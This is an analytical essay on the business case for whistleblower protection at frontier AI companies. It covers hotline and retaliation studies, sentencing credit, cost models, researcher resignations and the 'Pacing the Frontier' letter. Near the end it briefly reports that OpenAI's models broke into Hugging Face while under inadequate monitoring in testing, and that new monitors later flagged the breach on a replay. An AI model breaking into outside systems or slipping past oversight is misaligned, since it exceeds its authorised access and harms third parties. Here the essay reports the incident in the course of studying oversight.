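Organisations with hotlines probably also have better auditors and tighter payment controls, so the survey does not show that a hotline itself halves losses. The survey also includes only frauds that somebody discovered, so hotlines could lower the median loss without preventing any theft, by bringing in reports of petty thefts that other organisations never notice. ACFE claims only that anti-fraud controls are associated with lower losses and quicker detection. The three controls it highlights in its 2026 summary are surprise audits, management review and data monitoring.

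In the survey, frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, compared with $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. The most valuable reports may therefore concern the people best able to suppress them. This is a weakness of any reporting channel that ends with an executive, as Anthropic's does.

Internal reports of fraud are especially likely to save a company money because the company is the victim. The ACFE counts only schemes in which workers enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources, so stopping one early saves the employer money. A skipped safety test may mostly endanger people outside the company, so reporting it may save the company less.

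### Companies with busier hotlines pay less in settlements

Business-school professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch came closer to testing whether internal reports save money. They obtained hotline records from NAVEX, the vendor whose software Anthropic uses. The records covered nearly two million reports, according to Audit Analytics. Stubben and Welch describe their results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018).

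The sample contained more than 900 public companies. Staff had used the hotlines to report harassment, workplace hazards and theft as well as accounting problems. The researchers measured how actively each company used its system, partly by counting employee reports, and compared that with the company's later lawsuits and settlements. They did not see names or the text of reports.

The table shows the difference associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use. If use follows a bell curve, that increase is the gap between an average company and one that uses its hotline more than about 84% of companies do.

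| Outcome | Next year | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total value of settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These estimates come from the 2018 working paper, and a journal published the final version in 2020. The researchers also found no evidence that companies with busier hotlines were reported to regulators more often. That is mildly reassuring for a company that worries about teaching its staff to complain to the government, although the study could have missed a real effect.

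Companies whose hotlines received more reports faced fewer lawsuits, the opposite of what we would expect if frequent reporting were mainly a symptom of a troubled company. Stubben and Welch infer that every company has problems and that the number of reports reflects how well management finds out about them.

The argument addresses the possibility that bad companies get more reports, but good companies may get more too. Competent, honest managers probably encourage staff to speak up and also treat workers and customers well enough to avoid lawsuits. If good management causes both, a badly run company might save nothing by installing a better hotline.

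The study's findings strengthen this suspicion. Companies that actively used their hotlines were older and more profitable. Companies with weak governance used them less, as did companies whose accounts had more of the adjustments that researchers treat as a sign of earnings manipulation. Statistical controls can adjust for age and profitability, but they can hardly adjust for honesty. The larger three-year figures are consistent with either explanation. Lawsuits can take years to be filed, so the benefits of fixing problems early should grow with time, but good management also tends to last.

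Low report counts can also have an unhealthy cause. In NAVEX's *Research Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, the same researchers write that many executive teams had a stated "goal" of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by never telling its staff that the reporting system exists. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. NAVEX sells reporting systems, so it benefits if companies believe that more reports are healthy, but the point about aiming for zero reports is sound.

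The bigger problem for AI companies is that the study measured hotline use, not protection. A company can get more reports by advertising its hotline or simplifying a web form. Nearly every company in the sample should have had some channel, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to take anonymous complaints about accounting. Not all comply fully. Audit Analytics counted 244 companies that had reported a missing or inadequate whistleblower policy or hotline as a material weakness since 2008. Still, the study mostly compares companies by how much their hotlines are used, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would gain by promising never to interfere with a whistleblower's vested equity.

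A better test would follow companies that adopted stronger protection for reasons unrelated to how well they were run. For example, if a law required protection only at firms above a certain size, researchers could compare firms just above the threshold with those just below it. Until someone runs such a test on safety reports, Stubben and Welch's figures are decent evidence that welcoming reports doesn't increase a company's legal bills, but weak evidence of how much protection would reduce those bills.

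### What it costs when an allegation becomes public

Share prices give a rough idea of what a company can lose when an employee takes an allegation outside the company. *Whistle Blowing Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010) examines firms whose employees had publicly accused them of financial misdeeds. Over the five days around the announcement, the firms' shares fell by an average of 2.8% after adjustment for the market, and by 7.3% where the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. The accused firms were also more likely than similar firms to restate their accounts and face shareholder lawsuits, and they tended to improve their governance afterwards.

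For a company worth $100 billion, a 2.8% fall is $2.8 billion, far more than a hotline would cost. But an internal report would not have prevented the whole loss. Some of the fall reflects investors learning that the business was less profitable than it had claimed, which they would also have learned if the company had honestly corrected the problem itself. Only the part caused by delay, concealment and lost trust was avoidable, and the price drop doesn't show how large that part was. Allegations that reach the public are also probably worse than the average hotline report.

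Exposure seems to change how companies behave. Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, used government records of employee whistleblower cases. The cases concerned retaliation and dated from 2003 to 2010, according to *New Study Finds That Whistleblowers Deter Corporate Malfeasance*, a summary by Constantine Cannon, a law firm with a whistleblower practice. Accused companies reduced both financial misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance relative to control firms, and the effect lasted at least two years after the year of the allegation. Wilde, quoted in Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, explains that managers take a complaint as a warning that regulators may soon look more closely.

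POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* notes that the accused companies had been significantly more likely than others to misreport before anyone came forward. That suggests many of the complaints had substance. But the companies may also have improved for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing, since companies that behave unusually badly in one period often look more ordinary in the next. Comparing them with a control group rules this out only if the control companies started out equally bad.

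Wilde's study is weaker evidence for the business case than its title might suggest. The employees in his sample had complained of retaliation, so he measured what happened after exposure at companies that may well have failed to protect anyone. And a company that becomes less aggressive about tax may pay more of it, which benefits the public but not necessarily shareholders.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Wilde and colleagues, 2017) compared employee allegations with the full set of enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation, and found that cases involving a whistleblower ended in higher monetary penalties for the companies and employees. Whistleblowers may supply better evidence, or they may come forward mainly in the worst cases. If better evidence explains the higher penalties, a company that drives an employee to the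 regulator is giving the regulator evidence that could increase its own penalty.

### Credit for reporting one's own crimes

American criminal law rewards companies that find and disclose their own offences. Under chapter eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines, a federal judge starts with a base fine, which often depends on what the company gained or what its victims lost. The judge then multiplies it by a range that depends on the company's "culpability score", which starts at 5 and rises with aggravating facts, such as executives' involvement in the crime.

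An effective compliance programme takes 3 points off. To qualify, the programme must let staff report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation, so some whistleblower protection is a condition of the discount. Reporting the offence promptly, before the government is about to discover it, takes off 5 points if the company also cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. For an invented base fine of $10 million and no aggravating facts, the effect would be:

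| What the company did | Score | Multiplier | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10m to $20m |
| Ran an effective compliance programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4m to $8m |
| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5m to $2m |

Companies rarely receive the sentencing discount for having a compliance programme, though it can be valuable. The US Sentencing Commission counted only 11 recipients among almost 5,000 organisations sentenced over three decades. This figure understates the value of compliance programmes, because prosecutors may never charge the companies with the best ones.

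Prosecutors' decisions matter more. Under the policy the Justice Department's Criminal Division adopted in May 2025, a company would avoid prosecution if it voluntarily disclosed its misconduct, cooperated fully and put things right, and if there were no aggravating circumstances. It would still have to surrender its profits from the offence.

A disclosure normally earns this credit only if it reaches the department before the government knows about the offence. The policy made an exception for cases where a worker reported to both the company and the department. The company could still qualify if it disclosed within 120 days of the internal report, even if the worker had reached the department first. A company can't use that exception if its staff are afraid to report internally and go straight to prosecutors instead.

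These policies apply to crimes. The engineer's company committed no crime by skipping the explosives test, so it has nothing to report and no fine to reduce. Breaking SB 53's transparency rules brings a civil penalty, which the policies don't cover. Enforcement credit therefore gives an AI company a good reason to protect staff who report fraud, sanctions violations or lies to investors, but little reason to protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

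### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI company has five serious faults a year, and each costs $2 million if someone reports it early and $40 million if nobody does. Staff currently report 30% of these faults. A protection programme costing $5 million a year would raise that to 60%. For the moment, assume the company fixes every fault it hears about and pays the whole cost of those it misses.

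Without the programme, staff report an average of 1.5 faults a year and miss 3.5. The expected cost is 1.5 × $2 million plus 3.5 × $40 million, or $143 million. With the programme, they report 3 and miss 2, and the expected cost falls to $86 million. The programme therefore saves $57 million a year, or $52 million after its own cost.

That conclusion holds up well even if protection works much less well than assumed. Each additional early report saves $38 million, so the programme would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a report by only 3 percentage points. A company in this position could therefore adopt the programme without knowing whether protection has a large or small effect, which the hotline studies leave uncertain.

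The conclusion is far more sensitive to the assumption that the company pays the whole late cost. Suppose it pays only a share, *s*, while the public, its customers or its insurers pay the rest. The company still pays the full $2 million for every early repair. The programme brings in 1.5 additional early reports a year, so the company's gross saving, in millions of dollars, is:

1.5 × (40*s* − 2) = 60*s* − 3

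| Company's share of the late cost | Fault costs without the programme | Fault costs with it | Gross saving | After the $5m programme cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $143m | $86m | $57m | $52m |
| 50% | $73m | $46m | $27m | $22m |
| 25% | $38m | $26m | $12m | $7m |
| About 13% | $21.7m | $16.7m | $5m | $0 |
| 5% | $10m | $10m | $0 | −$5m |

At a share of 5%, a fault found late costs the company $2 million, the same as repairing it early, so the company gains nothing from hearing about it. The whistleblower protection programme breaks even at a share of about 13% and loses money below that.

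A company that ignores some of its internal reports has less financial reason to protect the people who make them, because the break-even share rises. If it acts on only half of the reports, the programme produces 0.75 additional repairs a year instead of 1.5, and the company must bear about 22% of the late cost for the programme to break even.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Suppose the company's share is 10%. The programme saves it $3 million and costs $5 million, so a company that cared only about profit would turn it down. But the programme would have spared outsiders $54 million of harm a year, leaving the company and outsiders together $52 million better off.

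Nobody knows how much of the harm from a fault an AI company would bear, and the share must vary enormously between faults. Theft of model weights hurts the company directly, because a rival can use what the company spent heavily to train. Most of the harm from an explosives attack falls on the victims and their families. To recover damages from the company, they would have to show that the model contributed to the attack and that the company was legally at fault. Harm spread thinly over millions of people may never reach a court.

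A company's savings from preventing the largest harms are also limited, because it can't pay out more than it owns. If a model helped to cause $5 trillion of damage and its developer was worth $500 billion, the developer's owners could lose at most a tenth of the total. In the invented example, that share is too low for the programme to save the company money, even if the courts take everything. Executives who expect to leave before the damage appears may take even less of it into account.

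Reputation, however, strengthens the financial case for protection. After a disaster, customers might leave a company even if no court would hold it liable, and governments might restrict its products. In the example, the programme breaks even if each late fault would cost the company only about $5.3 million, and a single large customer could be worth more than that. The business case for protecting reports about public dangers therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders find out which company was responsible and what it knew.

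A purely self-interested company can encourage internal reports so that it discovers fewer faults late, or it can reduce the cost of late discoveries by keeping them quiet. OpenAI's old exit agreements could help a company keep them quiet. If employees are free to disclose problems externally, ignoring a problem costs the company more, so an internal warning is worth more to it.

The same reasoning predicts that companies will handle reports about their own losses more carefully than reports about dangers to others. OpenAI's 2026 policy fits this prediction. It provides deadlines and an investigator for reports of misconduct, but neither for safety concerns. The difference may instead exist because many safety concerns are technical disagreements that an investigator can't settle by interviewing witnesses. But OpenAI could set a deadline for answering safety concerns as easily as it does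 for misconduct reports.

Governments can increase the company's share of the cost through liability or fines, and the size of the fine matters a lot. If every late fault in the example also broke SB 53 and brought one maximum penalty, the statute's $1 million would lower the break-even share only from about 13% to 11%. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would have made the programme profitable even for a company that paid for none of the other harm.

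## Does it help an AI company hire and keep researchers?

Whistleblower protection may help an AI company hire and keep researchers, but the evidence is too thin to show how much. A company has this reason to protect whistleblowers even if a faulty model would mostly harm outsiders, because much of the harm from driving away a good researcher falls on the company itself. However, the best-known researchers who resigned in 2026 objected to the direction of the industry, which no reporting policy can change.

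Few people can do frontier research, rivals will hire them at once, and many of them care about safety. A company that seems to punish dissent may therefore lose them, which gives it a reason to protect whistleblowers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says companies are scared that their staff will conclude "they're the bad guys", and that hiring and retention will then suffer. He campaigns for more pressure on AI companies and offers no figures for the claim.

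### Leaving and speaking up

Suppose a rival offers a job to the engineer who found the skipped explosives test. She can take it, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit, or stay and report the problem, which he called voice. If she leaves, the company loses her work and may never learn why she went, whereas a report gives it a chance to fix the problem and keep her. The rival's offer gives her managers more reason to heed her warning, because they know she can leave, but it also gives her less reason to spend months arguing with them.

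Protection makes speaking up less risky, so some people who would have left quietly may stay and report instead. It can also remove a reason for leaving. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about AI's risks, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher with a secure right to speak in public would not have to resign first, but OpenAI's current policy doesn't include that right.

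But speaking up can also hasten a departure. An engineer who reports a problem and sees nothing happen can no longer tell herself that management doesn't know about it. In a post quoted by The American Bazaar, Jan Leike, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about core priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a breaking point. He now leads safety research at Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders apparently knew what he thought, so a promise not to punish him for saying it would hardly have settled the disagreement.

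A made-up example shows how much retention depends on how the company responds to reports. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers develop a serious worry each year. Five of them report it if there is no protection, and 15 report it if there is. The rest stay quiet. Among those who stay quiet, 30% leave within the year. Among those who report, 10% leave if the company acts on the report and 50% leave if it doesn't.

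| Share of reports the company acts on | Departures without protection | Departures with protection |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 7.8 |

Under these assumptions, protection reduces departures only at a company that acts on more than half of its reports. If the company ignores most reports, protection leads more people to raise concerns and then see them ignored.

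The financial gain also depends on the company's size. If each departure costs $2 million in lost work and recruitment, the company that acts on 80% of reports saves $2.4 million a year for every 100 researchers. The $5 million protection programme in the earlier example would pay for itself through retention alone at a company with about 210 researchers.

A company could also want to protect whistleblowers to keep its critics on staff. An employee with a salary, unvested shares and an official place to complain may be less likely to call a journalist. The company would count her staying as a retention success even if it never fixed the problem she knew about.

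### What draws researchers to a company

Pay at AI companies is high enough to pull people out of other careers. In Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, a June 2026 edition of the Transformer newsletter, Celia Ford reported that median pay for American professors ranged from $80,000 to $124,000 across philosophy, political science and economics. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times as much. Ford suggested that access to the technology might tempt academics even more than the money. Her figures don't cover the people who train frontier models, whose pay may be very different.

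Shares give staff another reason to stay. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) says that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and by September was reportedly aiming for a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI was also preparing a listing, at a reported value of more than $1 trillion. An employee whose shares have yet to vest has a strong reason not to leave yet, whatever she thinks of the reporting channel.

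Concern about safety also leads people to leave their employers. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety. They went on to build one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026. At OpenAI he had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He told the Wall Street Journal that he went to Anthropic because it was known for its efforts to make models safe, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*. This is decent evidence that a reputation for safety can attract a researcher from a rival. However, Coxon credited the company's safety work in general. A whistleblowing policy may contribute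 to such a reputation, but so do published research, safety testing and what the chief executive says in interviews.

For similar reasons, higher retention at one company wouldn't show that its reporting policy kept people there. If Anthropic lost fewer researchers than OpenAI, the reason might be that its shares had risen faster, that more of its staff were still waiting for their shares to vest, or that it had hired people who were already more committed to its mission. The publication dates wouldn't support crediting the policy either, because OpenAI published its first one 14 months before Anthropic did. If publication kept people from leaving, OpenAI should have had the advantage throughout 2025.

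Retention rankings from venture-capital firms such as SignalFire can't separate these causes. Investors also have a financial interest in how the industry looks, so it's worth checking how they counted. A more useful comparison would follow one company before and after it strengthened its protections, alongside a rival that didn't change its own. Even then, a stock-market listing in the same year could affect retention enough to hide the effect of the protections.

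### The resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in the same week of February as Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, Global News noted. In a letter to colleagues that he also made public, Sharma wrote that the world was "in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. He wanted work closer to his own values, which an anonymous hotline probably could not have given him.

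An earlier departure from OpenAI, that of economic researcher Tom Cunningham in September 2025, seems to have had more to do with what the company let its researchers say. The American Bazaar reports that he told colleagues in an internal message that he was frustrated by the company's growing reluctance to publish research critical of AI use. A policy that protects reports of danger would not necessarily have helped him, because a decision not to publish a paper is rarely a safety violation.

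Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly", and accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses humans and builds its own successors. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that he decided to leave the industry.

*Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners on safety. He did not complain that Anthropic had silenced him or hidden a particular fault. He feared that competition would eventually force even a careful company to take greater risks. An internal report can lead a company to run a test it skipped, but Anthropic's compliance officers can't make OpenAI or a Chinese developer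 slow down.

Coxon at first meant only to leave. International Business Times reports that he then decided the resignation itself could be useful, and used it to urge other researchers to call for different conditions. This complicates Hirschman's distinction between leaving and speaking up, because Coxon did both at once. Even a better internal channel is a poor substitute for a resignation that reaches a worldwide audience.

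Giving up his equity was also a costly signal, from an employee rather than a company, and it made his warning harder to dismiss as marketing. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before their shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her.

A promise not to take away vested equity would not have affected Coxon's Anthropic shares, since none had vested. It may have mattered for his OpenAI shares, which he still held when he criticised both companies. Under the exit terms that OpenAI abandoned in 2024, a former employee who spoke as he did could have put those shares at risk. His case shows that dropping such terms can free former staff to criticise a company, which is good for public debate but does not obviously benefit the company.

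Public resignations are becoming harder for companies to ignore. Fortune compared the number of views that three departing researchers' posts received on X:

| Researcher | Company | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

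The counts cover different periods, and they don't measure how many recruits a company lost. A frontier company's ability to hire the researchers it wants depends on a few hundred people, who probably knew about these worries already. If even a handful of them turned down an offer because of Coxon's post, that would matter more to Anthropic than the other 100 million views.

Two of Coxon's colleagues supported him in public without leaving Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that developers keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of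 less responsible competitors.

These posts are the best public evidence that senior staff at Anthropic feel able to speak. With a stock-market listing expected within weeks, it was an awkward time for an employee to say that the company had no plan. But Anthropic's leaders have long talked about catastrophic risk, so agreeing with Coxon was not especially controversial there. The company's response to a junior engineer who accused a named executive of skipping a test would show much more about how far its tolerance extends.

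Neither Mills nor Gonzales reports that Coxon had used Anthropic's reporting channel or that he feared punishment, so it is unclear whether he reported anything internally, whether anyone answered, and whether a different answer would have kept him at the company. There is even less evidence about researchers who resign quietly. Someone who left because she was afraid to speak at work may well be afraid to speak afterwards, so we probably hear least about the departures that protection could have prevented.

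### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees of the leading AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. As Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

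Hundreds of employees signed a public letter criticising an AI race, with the approval of many of their bosses. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it too, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A day after the letter's release, the blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories were mostly supporting a position that management had already accepted. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 was a better test of dissent, because its signatories told companies to change their own contracts.

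Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) are anonymous in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user posted on the day of publication. The list doesn't include their reasons. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or visa trouble. If so many people preferred not to be named when backing a letter that their own leaders had approved, a named complaint against those leaders must look much riskier.

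Of the signatures, 533 came from Anthropic staff, 330 from OpenAI staff, 191 from Google staff and 62 from Meta staff. We can't use these counts to rank the companies by how safe their employees feel, because the companies differ greatly in size and signing was easier where the chief executive had also signed.

Seventy signatories also left public comments, most of them about competition and the need for coordination, not about retaliation or equity. A few criticised their own employers or the industry's promises. Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary industry commitments. Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, reported seeing the pace of AI put pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. An employer that tolerates such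 comments gets some of the benefit of letting employees speak up without giving anything up, though general worries are much less useful to it than a report about a specific test.

Jasmine Wang, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October for disputed reasons, also signed the letter. OpenAI supported the letter, so her signature is unlikely to explain the dismissal. Coxon's signature shows that being free to join a public appeal doesn't necessarily keep someone in the job. He and Anthropic's chief executive both wanted companies to coordinate, but Coxon left because he thought the race was too dangerous to take part in while waiting for that.

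### Do better reporting systems make staff more loyal?

AIWI claims strong empirical support for the business case for better reporting systems, including greater employee loyalty. As an example of the case's appeal, it cites shareholder representatives who have called on Google to improve its system. But demand from some investors isn't evidence that a better system would make any researcher stay longer.

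AIWI found in interviews that many current and former insiders at frontier AI companies did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. The interviewees were not a random sample, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually suspicious. But a policy that staff have never read can't do much to keep them. Publishing the policy would help applicants more than existing staff, because staff can in principle read it already, while applicants currently have no way to compare Google DeepMind's internal rules with OpenAI's.

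Even if a survey found that staff were more loyal at companies with better reporting channels, the channels might not be the cause. Good management could explain both, as with Stubben and Welch's hotline figures.

The missing test would measure how much whistleblower protection affects researchers' choices between job offers. An economist could show each participant pairs of realistic offers and randomly vary the pay, equity, computing resources and whistleblower rights. If adding court-enforceable rights persuaded as many people to accept an offer as adding $50,000 to the annual salary did, the rights would be worth about $50,000 a year to the typical participant. The company could compare that figure with the cost of providing the rights.

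People may overstate how much they value principles when the job offers are imaginary. A company could get better evidence by sending a clear summary of its protections to a randomly chosen half of the candidates with real offers, then comparing acceptance rates. This would measure the effect of telling candidates about the protections, and it would work only if the protections were good enough to be worth advertising.

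Testing retention is harder because there are so few researchers. Suppose 15% of them normally leave each year and protection would cut that to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment would need about 2,000 researchers with the protection and 2,000 without it. A single frontier company would struggle to find that many, and it could hardly promise half of its staff that it won't retaliate against them while withholding that promise from the rest. Several companies would have to introduce protections at different times and share their departure figures, which they have little wish to do because they compete for the same people.

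## When do staff and outsiders believe a voluntary promise?

Staff and outsiders have reason to believe a voluntary promise when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Little of what AI companies have published so far meets that condition, because the company can usually rewrite the policy, judge its own compliance and keep the results private. This also hurts the company, because a promise nobody believes won't encourage more reports or attract recruits.

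### How a promise can carry information

Suppose the engineer who found the skipped explosives test has job offers from two companies. Managers at the careful company rarely punish anyone for bad news, while managers at the careless one often do. Both companies say they welcome concerns, so she can't tell which is which.

This example uses invented numbers to compare a careful AI company with a careless one. Either company would gain 8 a year from being believed careful, through easier hiring and lighter scrutiny. Each could give its staff a right to sue over retaliation, and each successful claim would cost it 4. The careful company expects to lose one claim every two years, so the right would cost it 2 a year. The careless company expects to lose three a year, so the same right would cost it 12. A policy document with no enforceable rights would cost either company 1.

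| What the company offers | Careful company's gain if believed | Careless company's gain if believed | Who offers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable protection | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 12 = −4 | Only the careful company |
| A bare policy document | 8 − 1 = 7 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Both |

The enforceable right is a costly signal, and the engineer can safely infer that the company offering it is careful. She can infer nothing from the document, because both companies publish one. Once readers realise this, they will no longer value a company at 8 for publishing it. If half of all companies are careful, readers who can't tell them apart will value each at 4, which leaves each company with 3 after paying for its document. Dropping the document could still be a mistake, because readers might assume a company without one is careless and value it at 0. Both companies may therefore go on publishing policies even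 though readers learn nothing from them.

Enforceable protection distinguishes the careful company from the other only if being believed is worth more than 2 and less than 12. If only a fifth of the audience can tell an enforceable promise from an unenforceable one, the reward falls to 1.6, and even the careful company won't offer the protection. The careful company will also decline if baseless lawsuits add more than 6 a year to the cost. A refusal is then no longer a sign that a company has something to hide.

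If being believed were worth 15, both companies would offer the right to sue. The engineer would learn nothing about their character from the offer, but she could sue either of them, which may matter more to her.

The careless company's executives might also copy the promise because they expect to leave before the lawsuits arrive. If they care about only half of the later loss, they weigh a loss of 6 against a gain of 8. The engineer therefore has more reason to believe a promise if breaking it would hurt the company quickly.

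### Why published policies are weak signals

The main weakness of AI companies' promises is that at-will clauses in staff contracts probably override them. Where no statute protects the report, a company could break its promise and suffer only damage to its reputation, and only if the public found out. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy doesn't state that some of its commitments may be purely voluntary, so an employee could rely on a protection she doesn't have.

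Who receives a report also matters. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by the legal department. A company's lawyers have no duty to pass a complaint to the government, and attorney-client privilege may let them keep their discussions of the report confidential. In a retaliation lawsuit, those discussions could be the best evidence of why the company dismissed someone. OpenAI gave its Compliance team the central role in 2026, which helps, but it has not promised to give up privilege over investigations, and AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives.

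A careful company could distinguish itself relatively easily by letting staff appeal managers' decisions on their reports to a board committee. If its managers usually handle reports well, the committee would seldom overturn their decisions, while a careless company would face many embarrassing reversals. OpenAI still offers no appeal to its board's safety committee.

Publishing what happens to staff who make internal reports would also hurt a careless company more than a careful one, but the results are hard to interpret when few people report. Suppose 20 people report in a year and five of them leave within the next 12 months. If 15% of the company's staff normally leave each year, we would expect three departures, but chance alone would produce five or more about 17% of the time. An outside auditor would learn much more from the files on those five departures than from the total alone.

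Without such figures, the engineer has to judge the company by its past behaviour. AIWI tells insiders to look at court filings, press coverage and how the company treated people who spoke up before. It also suggests considering whether senior managers are likely to know about the problem already. If they approved skipping the test, her report gives them no new information and identifies her as an opponent.

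### What would make a promise binding

A company that wanted people to believe it could make several changes to its employment contracts:

- State that the promise not to retaliate is a term of the contract and overrides the at-will clause.
- Fix the rules on the day of the report, so that a later version of the policy can't weaken them for that worker.
- Continue the worker's pay and vesting if the company dismisses her within a year of her report, until a court or an independent arbiter rules on the case.
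- Require the company to prove that it had another reason for the dismissal, as SB 53 already can for covered workers.
- Give the worker's lawyer the investigation file, including material the company could otherwise withhold as privileged.
- Let contractors and former staff enforce the same terms.

Continued pay would address the problem of executives who don't expect to be around for the lawsuit, because the company would start paying at once. But an employee who expected dismissal for poor work could abuse it by filing a weak report to secure another year's salary. The company could limit this by excluding reports made after a documented performance process had begun and by requiring reasonable cause for the concern. Some abuse would remain, and a careful company would have to accept it in order to be believed.

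A company could still retaliate despite these terms. One worth $1 trillion might be willing to pay an engineer several million dollars to get rid of her. But the contract would give her compensation and a way to obtain evidence, and it would make repeated retaliation expensive.

### How often organisations punish people who report

Promises would matter less if retaliation were rare. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample of cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020 and covering 15 industries. The researchers recorded 58 pieces of information on each case, covering the person, the organisation and what followed, mostly from interviews and press reports.

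They found retaliation in 57% of the cases, or 67% if we include those where the sources left it unclear whether retaliation took place.

| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

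The engineer can't use these figures to estimate her own risk of retaliation. The lists contain famous cases, and retaliation helps make a case famous. A manager who thanks an employee and fixes the problem rarely makes the news. The lists also include only whistleblowers who got a report out, so they miss those who stayed silent out of fear. Even if the lists were representative of all whistleblowers, 30 cases are so few that the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 39% to 81%. Also, 43% of the cases come from government, with intelligence the most common field, and the pressures there differ from those at a software company.

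The study is more useful on how whistleblowers change whom they tell. Half of them first told someone inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside. Beri and Baker report that another study, without the same bias towards famous cases, found the same shift. This is consistent with people going outside when internal reports fail, although lists of notable whistleblowers would miss cases that managers resolved well.

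Doubt that anyone would act deterred people about as much as fear of retaliation did. The doubt was present in 40% to 83% of the cases, and the fear in 43% to 83%. The ranges are wide because sources often don't record what someone was afraid of before speaking.

OpenAI may have given its staff a reason for such doubt. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a congressional letter described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The letter cites The New York Times for the executives' reply, which was that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. In late October, OpenAI announced that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. Spotting a known attack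 is easier than spotting a new one, but the result suggests that the two employees raised a problem worth fixing. No reports suggest that OpenAI punished them.

### Is it riskier to report inside the company?

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues finding that workers who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. It adds that raising a concern internally may increase the risk to the worker. The 90% figure can't show whether this is true, because it leaves out how many people reported internally without suffering retaliation.

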